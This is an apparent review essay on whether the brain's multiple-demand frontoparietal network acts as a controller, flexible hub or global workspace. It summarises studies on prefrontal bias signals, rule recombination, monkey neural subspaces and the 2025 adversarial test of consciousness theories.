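If the prefrontal cortex biases other regions, disturbing it should change their activity. In an early test that Miller and Cohen review, Tomita and colleagues cut the fibres that directly connect the left and right temporal cortex in monkeys, so that each side received visual input from only half of the visual field. When a picture appeared on one side and the monkey had to recall its partner, neurons on the other side still reflected the recalled picture, after a delay. This stopped when the researchers also cut the connection between the two halves of the prefrontal cortex. The result is strong evidence that the prefrontal cortex sends signals to the temporal cortex. But the signals carried information about which picture to recall, so they did more than add a uniform amount, like the +4 in the toy calculation.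 At least in these surgically altered brains, the information did pass through the prefrontal cortex.

Researchers can briefly disturb one region of a person's brain with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends magnetic pulses through the skull, while scanning the rest of the brain. The review *Concurrent TMS-fMRI* describes an experiment by Feredoes and colleagues in which people had to remember faces or scenes. Pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex changed activity in the region specialized for whatever the person was remembering, but only when a distracting picture was present. A region that biases other pathways should have this effect, because bias is hardly needed when nothing competes.

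Jackson, Feredoes and colleagues (2021), in *Concurrent neuroimaging and neurostimulation reveals a causal role for dlPFC*, went further and tested how stimulating the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex affects the information in other MD regions. Twenty people saw objects that were green or blue and angular or curved. In some blocks they reported the colour and ignored the shape, and in others they did the reverse. On every trial, the researchers delivered three pulses to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, starting 75 milliseconds after the object appeared. The pulses were strong on some trials and too weak to have much effect on others. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell, for example, green from blue using the pattern of activity in other MD regions. Chance accuracy was 50%.

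Strong pulses reduced decoding accuracy for the feature that people were attending to from 56.8% to 51.4%, which was no longer reliably above chance. Accuracy for the ignored feature hardly changed (54.2% with weak pulses and 55.0% with strong ones). Jackson and colleagues conclude that the region works mainly by strengthening relevant information. If it had been suppressing irrelevant information, disrupting it should have made the ignored feature easier to decode.

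The results in visual cortex fit the theory less well. In two higher visual areas, one responsive to objects and the other to colour, strong pulses reduced decoding of colour by more than nine percentage points. But this effect was no larger for relevant features than for irrelevant ones, even though biased competition most clearly predicts a selective effect in these regions. The pulses also had no measurable effect on task accuracy. The researchers stimulated only one site, so another MD region might have given the same result.

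The selective effect therefore occurred inside the MD network, so it does less to distinguish the two readings than it first seems. A network that was working out the answer would also lose relevant information if one of its parts stopped working properly. MD regions also carried the colour itself, which goes beyond the Stroop model, where the control unit represents the task of naming colours but not the particular colour. Miller and Cohen's full theory allows for this, since it expects prefrontal neurons to combine information about objects, rules and actions. However, the more of a problem's content the network holds, the less it resembles a switch operator.

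*Decoding Visual Spatial Attention Control* (Meyyappan, Rajan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that bias signals reach visual cortex. The study combined scans of 31 people from two laboratories. A cue told people to attend to the left or the right without moving their eyes, and a striped pattern appeared two to eight seconds later. Before the pattern appeared, the researchers could decode the attended side from activity in every visual area they examined, including primary visual cortex. People whose attended side was easier to decode also tended to judge the pattern better, whereas the overall size of the response predicted performance less well. Similarly, in the Stroop model, the task unit moves its pathway's resting activity into the sensitive range before any stimulus arrives.

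Meyyappan and colleagues did not test where the signal comes from. The usual view is that it comes from the dorsal attention network, which lies outside the MD core. In *Attention increases the spread of modality-invariant information across the cortex*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) also measured the effect of attention without identifying its source. People saw pictures and read short descriptions while attending to only one of the two. Information about content common to both formats was detectable in a small area of cortex without attention and in a much larger area with it.

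### What chooses the bias?

The main objection to guided activation theory is that it only relocates the hard part of the problem, which is choosing the task. If the prefrontal cortex signals to the rest of the brain which task to do, something must determine that signal. Philosophers and psychologists call this decision-maker a homunculus, a little person inside the head who would need another inside his own. Cohen and colleagues explicitly set the issue aside in the Stroop model, where the choice of task arrives from "some other module".

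Miller and Cohen reply that the brain could learn when to change its goals. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in bursts when something unexpectedly signals a reward, such as a banknote on the pavement. That is a good time for someone walking to work to switch goals and pick up the money. If the burst both lets a new goal into the prefrontal cortex and strengthens the connections that led to a reward, the brain can learn by itself when to switch.

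Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2006), in *Banishing the Homunculus*, turned this into a detailed model in which the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as gatekeeper. They test it on a task in which letters and numbers appear one at a time. If the last number was 1, the person presses the right-hand key whenever an X comes straight after an A. If the last number was 2, the target is a Y straight after a B. Anything else requires the left-hand key. The person therefore has to remember the number for a long time while repeatedly replacing the last letter in memory.

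Suppose the sequence is 1, C, A, X. The model handles it in these steps:

1. When the 1 appears, "Go" neurons in the striatum, the input part of the basal ganglia, fire. They silence a region that normally holds back the thalamus, a relay station for the cortex. This opens a gate to one small group of prefrontal neurons, a "stripe", which stores the 1.
2. When the C appears, "NoGo" neurons keep the gates shut, so the C does not overwrite anything.
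3. When the A appears, the gate to a different stripe opens and stores it. The first stripe keeps the 1.
4. When the X appears, the stored 1 and A together bias the response toward the right-hand key.

Learning which gates to open is difficult because storing the 1 has no benefit until an A and an X turn up later. The model solves this with a dopamine-based learning signal that strengthens the gating choices that tend to lead to success. Hazy and colleagues report that the model learns demanding memory tasks largely on its own. Miller and Cohen had left open how the brain can update one goal, such as the next chess move, while preserving another, such as the overall strategy, and the model offers an answer. The anatomy fits reasonably well, since the striatum includes the caudate nucleus, parts of which respond to difficulty as the MD network does.

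The model is a good reply to the charge of infinite regress, because its gatekeeper is a set of learned connections that needs no understanding of the task. It is less convincing as an account of how people handle new tasks, because it learns from repeated feedback, whereas a person can follow a rule such as Miller and Cohen's "wink whenever I say bumblydoodle" after hearing it once. Miller and Cohen doubt that the prefrontal cortex already contains a pattern for every such rule and suggest that it forms new ones rapidly, but they don't know how.

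Sometimes no instruction is available either. In *Neural Mechanisms of Willed Attention Control*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the same 31 people as Meyyappan and colleagues. They compared trials on which a cue told people which side to attend to with trials on which people chose for themselves. The dorsal attention network was active in both cases. Free choice also activated a set of frontal and parietal regions that closely resembles the MD network, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate and anterior insula. When the researchers pooled the two datasets, they could decode the chosen side from all of these regions, but not an instructed side. Xiong and colleagues propose that these regions make the decision and pass it to the dorsal attention network, which sends out the bias.

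On this evidence, regions like those of the MD network select the bias when nothing else does, which is more than a routing system should do. But neither side was better, so people had no reason to compare them. Brain rhythms in the half-second before the cue already predicted the choice with 56% to 57% accuracy. The choice may therefore have been closer to random than to a comparison of options against a goal.

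Solving real problems also requires coming up with options that nobody has supplied. In the task with numbers and letters, everything worth storing appears on the screen, and the gate only has to accept or reject it. In the Tower of Hanoi, separate stripes could hold the overall plan and the current subgoal, but something still has to generate the subgoal.

Miller and Cohen suggest that people handle unfamiliar situations by trial and error, starting with behaviours that worked in similar circumstances and then trying others until one succeeds. Each behaviour has its own prefrontal pattern, and reward strengthens the pattern for the successful one. This is a form of search, but it differs from planning because the person has to act to find out whether a behaviour works. Miller and Cohen list planning among their unsolved problems and suspect that it depends on the prefrontal cortex working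 with the hippocampus. Many people can solve the three-disc puzzle in their heads before touching a disc, which trial and error in the world cannot explain.

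## The case that the network is a flexible hub that recombines rules

Guided activation theory explains how people override a habit, but not how they follow a rule correctly the first time they hear it. It also applies mainly to the frontal part of the MD network. Flexible hub theory keeps the idea that control regions bias pathways elsewhere, but extends it to new tasks and to the whole frontoparietal network, which contains the core of the MD network (Cole, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013, *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control*).

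The flexible hub account has two main claims. The first is that frontoparietal regions connect widely and change the strength of those connections with the task. The second is that each familiar rule has its own pattern of connections, which the brain reuses in new tasks. Someone who has learned to press a left-hand button in one task would use the same links to the motor cortex when a new task requires that button. In WashU's *Brain's flexible hub network helps humans adapt*, Michael Cole compares these hubs to "a large Internet traffic router", which handles the traffic itself, unlike the railway switch operator in Miller and Cohen's analogy.

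### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

To create many tasks that differed only in their rules, Cole and colleagues combined four logic rules, four sensory rules and four motor rules into 64 combinations. In every task, people saw two words and pressed a button. For example, SAME–SWEET–LEFT INDEX means "press with your left index finger if the answer to 'is it sweet?' is the same for both words". People would press with the left index finger for "grape" and "apple", which are both sweet, and with the left middle finger for "leaf" and "candy", because only candy is sweet.

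Suppose a person has practised this task and also SECOND–GREEN–RIGHT MIDDLE, in which the second word decides the answer. The instruction SECOND–SWEET–LEFT INDEX is then new, but its parts are all familiar. The person has to check whether the second word names something sweet. For "leaf" and "candy" it does, so the person should now respond with the left index finger. According to flexible hub theory, the frontoparietal network brings back the connection patterns for SWEET and LEFT INDEX from the first task and the pattern for SECOND from the other.

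Fifteen people practised four of the 64 tasks for two hours, up to a week before the scan. Each of the 12 rules appeared in exactly one of the four, so people had practised every rule but only four of the combinations. Of the 60 new tasks, 36 share two rules with one practised task, and the other 24 take their rules from three different practised tasks. People did each new task only once in the scanner, on three pairs of words. They were over 90% accurate on both the new and the practised tasks.

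To measure how flexible each network was, Cole and colleagues divided the brain into 264 regions. For each task, they estimated how closely activity in each region tracked activity in every other, after removing the effect of two regions becoming active at the same moments. They then calculated the standard deviation of each connection's strength over the 64 tasks. A connection with a strength of 0.4 in every task would score 0, while one with a strength of 0 in half the tasks and 0.8 in the other half would score 0.4. A region's score is the average over all its connections, and a network's score is the average over its regions.

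The frontoparietal network scored 0.40, the highest of the ten networks, against 0.36 for the whole brain. Its connections with each of the other nine networks were also unusually variable. The dorsal attention and cingulo-opercular networks were often just as active during the tasks, but their connections changed less. However, only 10 of the 25 frontoparietal regions scored reliably above the brain's average, so the term "flexible hub" fits some parts of the network better than others.

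To test the second claim, that rules have reusable patterns, the researchers trained classifiers to decode rules from connection patterns in the new tasks, then applied them to the practised tasks. A classifier could succeed only if a rule produced a similar pattern in both.

| What the classifier had to identify | Correct | Chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic rule | 33.3% | 25% | 0.040 |
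| Sensory rule | 31.7% | 25% | 0.077 |
| Motor rule | 40.0% | 25% | 0.003 |
| Whole task, all three rules | 5.0% | 1.56% | 0.013 |

Cole and colleagues argue that any reliable transfer supports the theory, however low the accuracy. They also found that tasks with more rules in common had more similar connection patterns. But the decoding result is fragile. Fifteen people with four practised tasks each make 60 test cases, so 5% accuracy means three correct identifications, and chance would give about one. The result for the sensory rules missed the usual significance threshold. The motor network's own connections identified the motor rules about as well (41.7%).

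### Does the hub stay flexible outside the laboratory?

Cole and colleagues designed their tasks to make heavy demands on control. Caldinelli and Cusack (2021), in *The fronto‐parietal network is not a flexible hub during naturalistic cognition*, applied nearly the same measure to people watching films. They cut the brain recordings into 30-second stretches and treated each one as Cole's group had treated a task. In 15 people watching *Forrest Gump*, the frontoparietal network was slightly less flexible than the brain's average, and the dorsal attention network was more flexible. In 644 people watching a short Hitchcock thriller, the frontoparietal network was slightly more flexible than average but less flexible than the auditory and motor networks. Using stretches of up to four minutes did not change the conclusion.

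Caldinelli and Cusack conclude that being a flexible hub is a state the network can enter, rather than a permanent trait. This seems right. Cole's tasks kept the stimuli and timing much the same and varied the rules, while a film varies sights and sounds and gives the viewer no rules to follow. A network's flexibility score therefore probably depends a lot on what the experimenter changes. This only slightly weakens the case that the network is a controller, since a controller has little to reconfigure while someone watches a film. But it rules out the stronger claim that frontoparietal regions are always the brain's most adaptable connectors.

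### Following an instruction at the first attempt

Cole and other researchers call the ability to do a new task from instructions alone "rapid instructed task learning". The review *Cognitive Control* describes earlier experiments by Cole's group that measured activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex rather than connections. Classifiers trained to recognize a task's components from this activity transferred between familiar and new combinations, and people with stronger codes for the components tended to perform better. This partly answers Miller and Cohen's puzzle about the "bumblydoodle" rule, because people already know how to wink and how to listen for a word, so the brain has to combine these abilities rather than learn a new one.

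People are still slightly less accurate when they combine the rules in new ways. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) used a version of the 64 tasks with coloured bars and tones in place of words. People were correct on 87.7% of trials in the four practised tasks and 84.2% in new ones, where guessing would give 25%. They did slightly better on new tasks that shared two rules with a practised task (84.9%) than on those that shared one (83.5%). If the rules were perfectly reusable, accuracy would have been the same on all of these tasks. For ten of the 12 rules, accuracy also improved as people met the rule in more new combinations.

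Ito and colleagues then looked for a kind of brain code that would make recombination easy. Suppose a region had only two voxels, and their activity in four tasks was as follows:

| | Attend to RED | Attend to VERTICAL |
|---|---|---|
| Logic rule BOTH | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Logic rule EITHER | (1, 2) | (2, 5) |

Changing BOTH to EITHER lowers the first voxel's value by 2 and raises the second's by 1, whichever feature the person attends to. A brain with this code could work out the pattern for EITHER with VERTICAL without any experience of that combination, by adding the change it had learned with RED, (−2, +1), to the pattern for BOTH with VERTICAL, (4, 4), to get (2, 5). Ito and colleagues scored each region by the cosine of the angle between such changes, which is 1 when they are parallel and about 0 when they are unrelated.

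The regions that passed the significance test averaged 0.22 for logic rules, 0.15 for sensory rules and 0.29 for motor rules. None of these is close to 1, although noise in the scans lowers the scores. The regions' locations matter more for choosing between the two readings. Abstract codes for logic rules were mostly in frontoparietal areas, while those for sensory rules were mainly in higher visual areas and the dorsal attention network, and those for motor rules were in the sensory and motor cortex that controls the body. This suggests that the frontoparietal network doesn't store every rule, and that it contributes most when a task requires combining judgements, which no single sense can do.

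They also trained small artificial networks on the same tasks. A network that learned only four of the 64 combinations got 29% right on the others, hardly better than guessing. Networks that had first practised single rules reached 58%, and those that had practised pairs of rules reached 87%, close to people's accuracy. During this early training, accuracy rose along with parallel coding (a correlation of 0.88). Reuse therefore depended on both learning the single rules beforehand and practising combining them.

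### Shared codes in monkeys

Brain scans combine the activity of thousands of neurons, so recordings from single neurons are a better test of whether the brain reuses the same code. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025), Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained two monkeys on three tasks with overlapping parts. The monkeys saw an object whose color ranged from red to green and whose shape ranged from a rabbit to the letter T, and they answered by looking at one of four corners of the screen.

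| Task | What the monkey judges | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | shape | upper left or lower right |
| C1 | colour | upper left or lower right |
| C2 | colour | upper right or lower left |

Task C1 therefore combines the judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to read colour from activity during C2 could also read it during C1, even though the same colour called for different eye movements in the two tasks. A classifier for eye movements also worked across S1 and C1. A "subspace" is a set of activity patterns across many neurons that carries one kind of information, such as red versus green. During C1, colour information appeared in the colour subspace shared with C2 about 60 milliseconds before the response appeared in the movement subspace shared with S1, and the colour information predicted the response information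 from trial to trial.

The monkeys also had to work out which task applied, because the researchers switched tasks without any signal. A classifier could decode the monkey's current "belief" from prefrontal activity before the object appeared. When the monkeys went from S1 to C1 with a block of C2 in between, they at first tended to act as if S1 still applied. As the belief shifted toward C1, decoding accuracy rose from 64% to 69% for colour and fell from 53% to 49%, which is chance level, for shape. Biased competition theory would predict this pattern.

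This is the clearest evidence for reuse, but it doesn't cover the whole MD network. The colour code transferred more weakly and later in the parietal cortex, where the researchers recorded only 64 neurons, against 480 in the lateral prefrontal cortex. It did not transfer at all in the striatum, where Hazy and colleagues placed the gate that admits new goals. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* similarly describes a memory code that neurons reuse within one task. Greater overlap went with better performance in the medial prefrontal cortex but not in the posterior parietal cortex.

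The monkeys had also trained on all three tasks for months, including C1, so the study doesn't show that shared codes help with a new combination. Tafazoli and colleagues leave that to future work. Yet the tasks still shared codes in the lateral prefrontal cortex, even though long training might be expected to give each task its own code to prevent interference.

### Changing connections under uncertainty

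Cole's participants always knew which task to do. Leach, Stokes and colleagues (2026), in *Frontoparietal Hub Connectivity Integrates Information from Multiple Sources*, asked how connections change when people have to work out the task for themselves. Thirty-eight people saw a cloud of moving red and yellow dots and judged which colour was more common, with the majority sometimes as small as 51%. They then saw a face on top of a scene and had to classify either the face (male or female) or the scene (city or nature). In one hidden state, a red majority meant the face task and a yellow majority meant the scene task, and in the other the pairing was reversed. The state switched without warning every 10 to 20 trials, so people had to infer it from their errors.

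The researchers modelled this as combining two beliefs. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the dots were mostly red, and 90% sure that red currently means the face task. The face task is correct if both beliefs are right or both are wrong, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the dots are harder to judge and the person is only 60% sure they were mostly red, the probability falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The researchers measured uncertainty over the four possible combinations of colour and state as entropy, which is 0.94 bits in the first case and 1.44 in the second, out of a maximum of 2.

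When entropy was high, the most widely connected frontoparietal regions became more tightly coupled with the regions that carried information about the colour, the hidden state and the task. Coupling increased in 19% of the connections tested and decreased in none. Once the picture appeared, belief in the face task was associated with stronger coupling to the motor cortex for the left hand, which people used to answer it, and belief in the scene task with stronger coupling to the motor cortex for the right hand. In the preprint, this result came from an exploratory analysis after the main test had found no changes that survived correction, so it deserves less weight. According to the journal version, errors after uncertain choices increased coupling with regions for the inputs, the hidden state and the motor response.

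These changes suggest that the network does more than switching. *Frontoparietal Hubs Leverage Probabilistic Representations and Integrated Uncertainty to Guide Cognitive Flexibility*, an earlier study of the same data by Leach, Hollow and colleagues, concluded that separate regions encode the beliefs and the sensory evidence, and that frontoparietal regions integrate them. Kai Hwang, the senior researcher, says in the University of Iowa's *New study shows how the frontoparietal cortex manages information flow* (2026) that other areas "send what they have to the frontoparietal cortex for guidance". If so, the network helps work out which task applies, as well as setting it up. But coupling in fMRI has no direction, so the scans can't show whether the network computes the answer or receives it.

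### The same rule, heard and seen

A group that includes Duncan has made the most direct challenge to reuse. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, taught 32 people two rules for turning a position from one to four into a button press, and used the same rules in a visual and an auditory task. In the visual task, people saw four lines in turn and reported the position of the shortest. In the auditory task, they heard four tones and reported the position of the highest. Under one rule, "second" meant the far-left button, and under the other it meant the third button.

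Classifiers could tell the two rules apart from activity in multiple-demand regions, with 58.4% accuracy for lines and 57.4% for tones (chance was 50%). The voxels that contributed most to the two classifications overlapped by 33.4%, compared with 26.9% expected by chance. But a classifier trained on the lines scored 48.4% on the tones, and one trained on the tones scored 51.1% on the lines. The data were about six times more likely if there was no transfer from lines to tones than if there was some, and about nine times more likely for tones to lines. Codes for finger movements in the motor cortex did carry over between the two versions, so the method could detect transfer.

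Jackson and colleagues conclude that the network uses similar resources for both versions but codes the rule separately for each sense. This matters for flexible hub theory because the same tissue can serve many tasks even if it builds a new code each time, but learning transfers only if the code itself is the same. If "second means the far-left button" has one code for lines and another for tones, practice with the lines doesn't supply a code that can be reused for the tones.

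The findings on reuse contradict this less than they seem to. Tafazoli's tasks were all visual. Ito's tasks combined visual and auditory rules, but the parallel-coding score is an average over pairs of contexts. With two visual and two auditory sensory rules, 64 of the 120 pairs cross from one sense to the other, and the remaining 56 could make the average positive on their own. Scoring the two groups separately in the existing data would be an easy way to test whether the parallel coding holds across senses.

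In the new study, two different cues (two words or two symbols) announced each rule in each sense, and decoding did not transfer reliably between those cues either. That check had only half the training data, so it may have lacked power. But the classifiers may have picked up something about the cues, in which case the failure to transfer between senses would be little evidence about rules. People had also practised both versions for two sessions, which could have given each version its own code. Reuse therefore seems real within a sense, at least in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but unproven across senses.

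### Configuration or problem solving?

Even if the multiple-demand network reused rules perfectly, that would not settle whether it solves problems. In Cole's tasks, the instruction names all three rules, so people only have to set themselves up correctly and respond, without proposing or comparing combinations. Ito's artificial networks passed each input through two layers once, with no step at which they could generate and score candidates. After practising single rules and pairs, they still got 92% right on the full set of three-rule tasks, none of which they had trained on. Recombining rules can therefore be a matter of configuration alone, as the controller reading suggests.

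People who used the General Problem Solver gave it operators, and the program had to find the order in which to apply them. Newell and Simon regarded finding that order as problem solving. An instruction such as SECOND–SWEET–LEFT INDEX supplies both the operators and their arrangement, so following it doesn't involve problem solving in their sense.

Tafazoli's monkeys and the Iowa participants had more to do, because nobody told them which task applied. They had to use feedback to weigh a few fixed, familiar possibilities, which is a form of scoring. This is more than routing, but it isn't search, because they didn't have to come up with new possibilities.

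A defender of the problem-solver reading can reply that an efficient search would need reusable parts. Suppose people saw only pairs of words and the correct buttons, and had to discover which of the 64 tasks applied. They would have 64 candidates to test if they treated each task as a separate whole, but only 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 if they could test the logic, sensory and motor rules separately. Flexible hubs could make such a search practical, but the experiments on new instructions never required people to search.

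The nearest evidence comes from *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit*, which used a different kind of task. People had to work out for themselves how building blocks fit together to make a silhouette. The researchers looked for codes that can be added and subtracted, as Ito's rule codes can, so that a pattern for one block on top of another could help predict a new arrangement. They examined the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampal formation, which lie largely outside the MD network.

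## The case that the network broadcasts information: the global neuronal workspace

Flexible hub theory describes how the brain sets itself up for one task. But many problems take several steps, and the result of each step has to reach whichever part of the brain carries out the next. According to global workspace theory, this happens when a network centred on frontal and parietal cortex makes one piece of information at a time available to all the specialist regions, which do the rest of the processing.

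The global workspace began as a theory of consciousness. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that many specialized processors work in parallel and unconsciously, and that their contents become conscious only when a "global workspace" sends them to processors across the brain. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) object that Baars located this workspace in a diffuse system running through the brainstem and thalamus, which controls how awake a person is but not what the person is conscious of.

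Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, moved the workspace to the cortex and used it to explain mental effort. Seeing requires far more computation than working out 37 − 9, yet seeing feels effortless and the subtraction takes concentration. They proposed that the brain has dedicated processors for seeing, while a task for which those processors don't suffice has to recruit the workspace. The workspace consists of neurons with long axons that link distant areas of cortex. These neurons occur in many areas but are especially common in the dorsolateral prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex. Mashour and colleagues, who include Dehaene and Changeux, now describe the whole arrangement as a distributed "router".

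### From competition to broadcast

Suppose a digit flashes on a screen while someone is talking in the next room. According to the theory, the digit becomes available to the whole brain in these steps:

1. Specialist processors analyse the digit's shape, its colour and the voice in parallel, without the person being aware of it.
2. These signals compete for the workspace. Workspace neurons send connections back to the processors, amplifying some and suppressing others, so the outcome depends on both attention and the strength of each signal.
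3. If the digit's signal crosses a threshold, workspace neurons start to excite one another and the processors that feed them. Activity rises suddenly and sustains itself even after the digit has gone. This is called *ignition*. The active neurons also inhibit the rest of the workspace, which keeps the voice out.
4. The long axons carry the digit to processors for memory, speech, movement and evaluation, so the person can remember it, name it or use it in a sum.
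5. The digit stays in the workspace until attention lapses or the evaluation circuits count it as unhelpful, and then something else replaces it.

The evidence for ignition comes mostly from stimuli that people see on only some trials. Dehaene (2026), in *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, reviews an experiment in which a digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, followed by a ring of letters 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. The longer the delay, the easier the digit was to see. Early electrical responses grew smoothly with the delay, but a response about 370 milliseconds after the digit rose abruptly around the delay at which people began to report seeing it. In other experiments, unseen stimuli passed through nearly all the same stages as seen ones, only more weakly and briefly, and Dehaene accepts that the all-or-none description of ignition is a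 first approximation.

### A calculation in two steps

One way to work out 37 − 9 is to subtract ten and add one. Suppose the brain has one specialist that subtracts ten from a number and another that adds one, and that no pathway connects them.

| Content of the workspace | Specialist that the workspace amplifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | taking away ten | 27 |
| 27 | adding one | 28 |
| 28 | speech | "twenty-eight" |

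Neither arithmetic specialist can solve 37 − 9 alone, and they can't pass results to each other directly. The workspace combines them into a procedure by broadcasting the first specialist's result, 27, to the one that adds. But the first specialist also receives the 27, and if the workspace kept amplifying that specialist, it would subtract 10 again and produce 17. The workspace therefore has to change which specialist it amplifies as well as broadcast the intermediate result. Holding one content at a time helps because it prevents the adding specialist from working on 37.

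Ariel Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues compare this arrangement to a Turing machine, an idealized computer that works through any calculation one simple operation at a time. In the brain, many neurons working in parallel carry out each operation. *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* notes that computer models with this kind of central "routing" resource account well for the delays people show when they do two things at once.

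Those delays are the best evidence that the steps happen one at a time. In *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, Dehaene (2026) describes a study in which people did a number-comparison task with the right hand, then judged the pitch of a tone with the left. The tone came 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds after the number. The brain's early response was always timed to the tone, but at the short gaps the late response was delayed until the brain had finished with the number. The brain can apparently perceive the second stimulus while working on the first task, but a central stage of processing has to wait. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001) adds that novel combinations of operations require consciousness. Experiments with numbers flashed too briefly to see are consistent with this, since people seem able to carry out one step on such a number but not a chain of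 steps.

The table leaves out the plan of taking away ten and then adding one. If the workspace holds one content at a time, the plan must be stored elsewhere while the workspace holds 27. Dehaene and colleagues assign nested plans to "motor programming circuits", which include the premotor and posterior parietal cortex and the caudate nucleus, and count these as specialist processors. In this theory, the workspace selects and broadcasts information and puts steps in order, one at a time, while specialists perceive, remember, calculate and store plans. But parts of the posterior parietal cortex and the caudate also respond to difficulty as the MD network does, so the theory's division between workspace and specialists does not match the boundary of the MD network.

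### A search inside the router

The 1998 paper's simulation of the Stroop task gives a partial answer to where an idea such as rounding 9 to 10 comes from. The simulated network has input units for four colour words and four ink colours, output units for four names, and a set of workspace units with random connections to the rest. Workspace activity multiplies a processor's input by a factor between 0 and 2, whereas control in the model of Cohen and colleagues adds a fixed amount. For example, if the word has a weight of 3 and the ink a weight of 2, factors of 0.5 for the word and 1.5 for the ink give 1.5 for the word and 3 for the ink, so the network names the ink colour.

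The simulation starts with routine naming, which needs no workspace activity. After 20 trials the task changes without warning to naming the ink color of a conflicting word, and the network makes a run of errors because it keeps reading the word. Each error raises a "vigilance" signal, which makes the workspace more excitable, halfway to its maximum (from 0.2 to 0.6, for example). It also temporarily halves the strength of the connections between the workspace units that were active, so their pattern breaks up and a partly random one replaces it. Dehaene and colleagues call the next 30 or so trials a "search phase". The network eventually settles on a pattern that amplifies the ink color and suppresses the word, and each correct response then lowers vigilance by a tenth.

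This counts as search because the workspace proposes candidate patterns, evaluation circuits such as the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the anterior cingulate score them by reward, and the network keeps the one that works. The workspace and the evaluation circuits therefore carry out the search together. Defenders of the theory present it as an account of routing, but it gives the workspace the job of proposing candidates, one of the two jobs that the controller reading assigns to other regions.

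This search is limited, however. The candidates are settings of attention, and no pattern in the simulation corresponds to an intermediate result like 27 or a subgoal like clearing a disc. As in Miller and Cohen's trial and error, the network also has to respond before it gets feedback on a setting. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that evaluation circuits could evaluate the workspace's content internally before any action, which would be closer to planning, but the Stroop simulation relies on feedback from outside.

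### The 2025 adversarial test

In the most ambitious test of the theory, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared its account of consciousness with that of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself and locates it mainly in the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories, including Dehaene, agreed on the design and predictions in advance, and neutral teams (the Cogitate Consortium) collected and analysed the data.

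Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had fMRI, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. They saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and in one of three orientations. In each block they watched for two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters were irrelevant. The researchers used a third of the fMRI and MEG data to tune their methods and reported results from the rest.

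| Prediction of workspace theory | What the study found |
|---|---|
| The prefrontal cortex carries a stimulus's category and orientation, even when irrelevant to the task | Faces and objects were distinguishable (about 70% from the electrodes, chance 50%). Orientation was not, except for a weak MEG signal (35%, chance 33%) that may have leaked from visual areas |
| The prefrontal cortex ignites 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a stimulus appears, and again after it disappears | Many electrodes responded when the stimulus appeared. None of 655 showed the predicted pair of responses |
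| Face and object areas briefly synchronize with the prefrontal cortex | The preregistered measure showed no such effect in the predicted window. An exploratory measure did |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing response at the end of the stimulus as the most serious problem for workspace theory. The blank screen changed what people saw, so it should have updated the workspace, and electrodes in visual areas did record responses to the change. They also could not detect from prefrontal activity which individual face or object people were seeing. The rival theory's central prediction, sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, also failed.

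Defenders of the workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* that the study confirmed a prediction few other theories would make: clearly visible stimuli ignite the prefrontal cortex briefly, however long they last and whether or not they matter to the task. They add that every stimulus was easy to see, so the study could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, the theory's main concern. Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, argues that people may have stopped thinking about the picture before it vanished.

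Dehaene quotes a passage from *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) that already makes the second ignition conditional on people consciously noticing that the stimulus has gone, so this explanation wasn't made up afterwards. But nobody measured whether they noticed, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

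*Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* partly tests Dehaene's claim. People judged a sound that came just as a picture appeared or disappeared. The picture's appearance slowed their response to the sound even when the picture was irrelevant, while its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect. This supports Dehaene if slowing is a good measure of conscious access, but that assumption comes from the workspace theory itself. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons.

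### What bears on routing

Much of this dispute could be settled either way without affecting the account of how the brain solves 37 − 9. Even if the back of the cortex is enough for the experience of seeing a face, frontal and parietal regions could still pass the result of one mental step to the next. Dehaene (2026), in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, describes conscious access as "a global and flexible routing system", but the claim about routing could be true even if the claim about experience is false.

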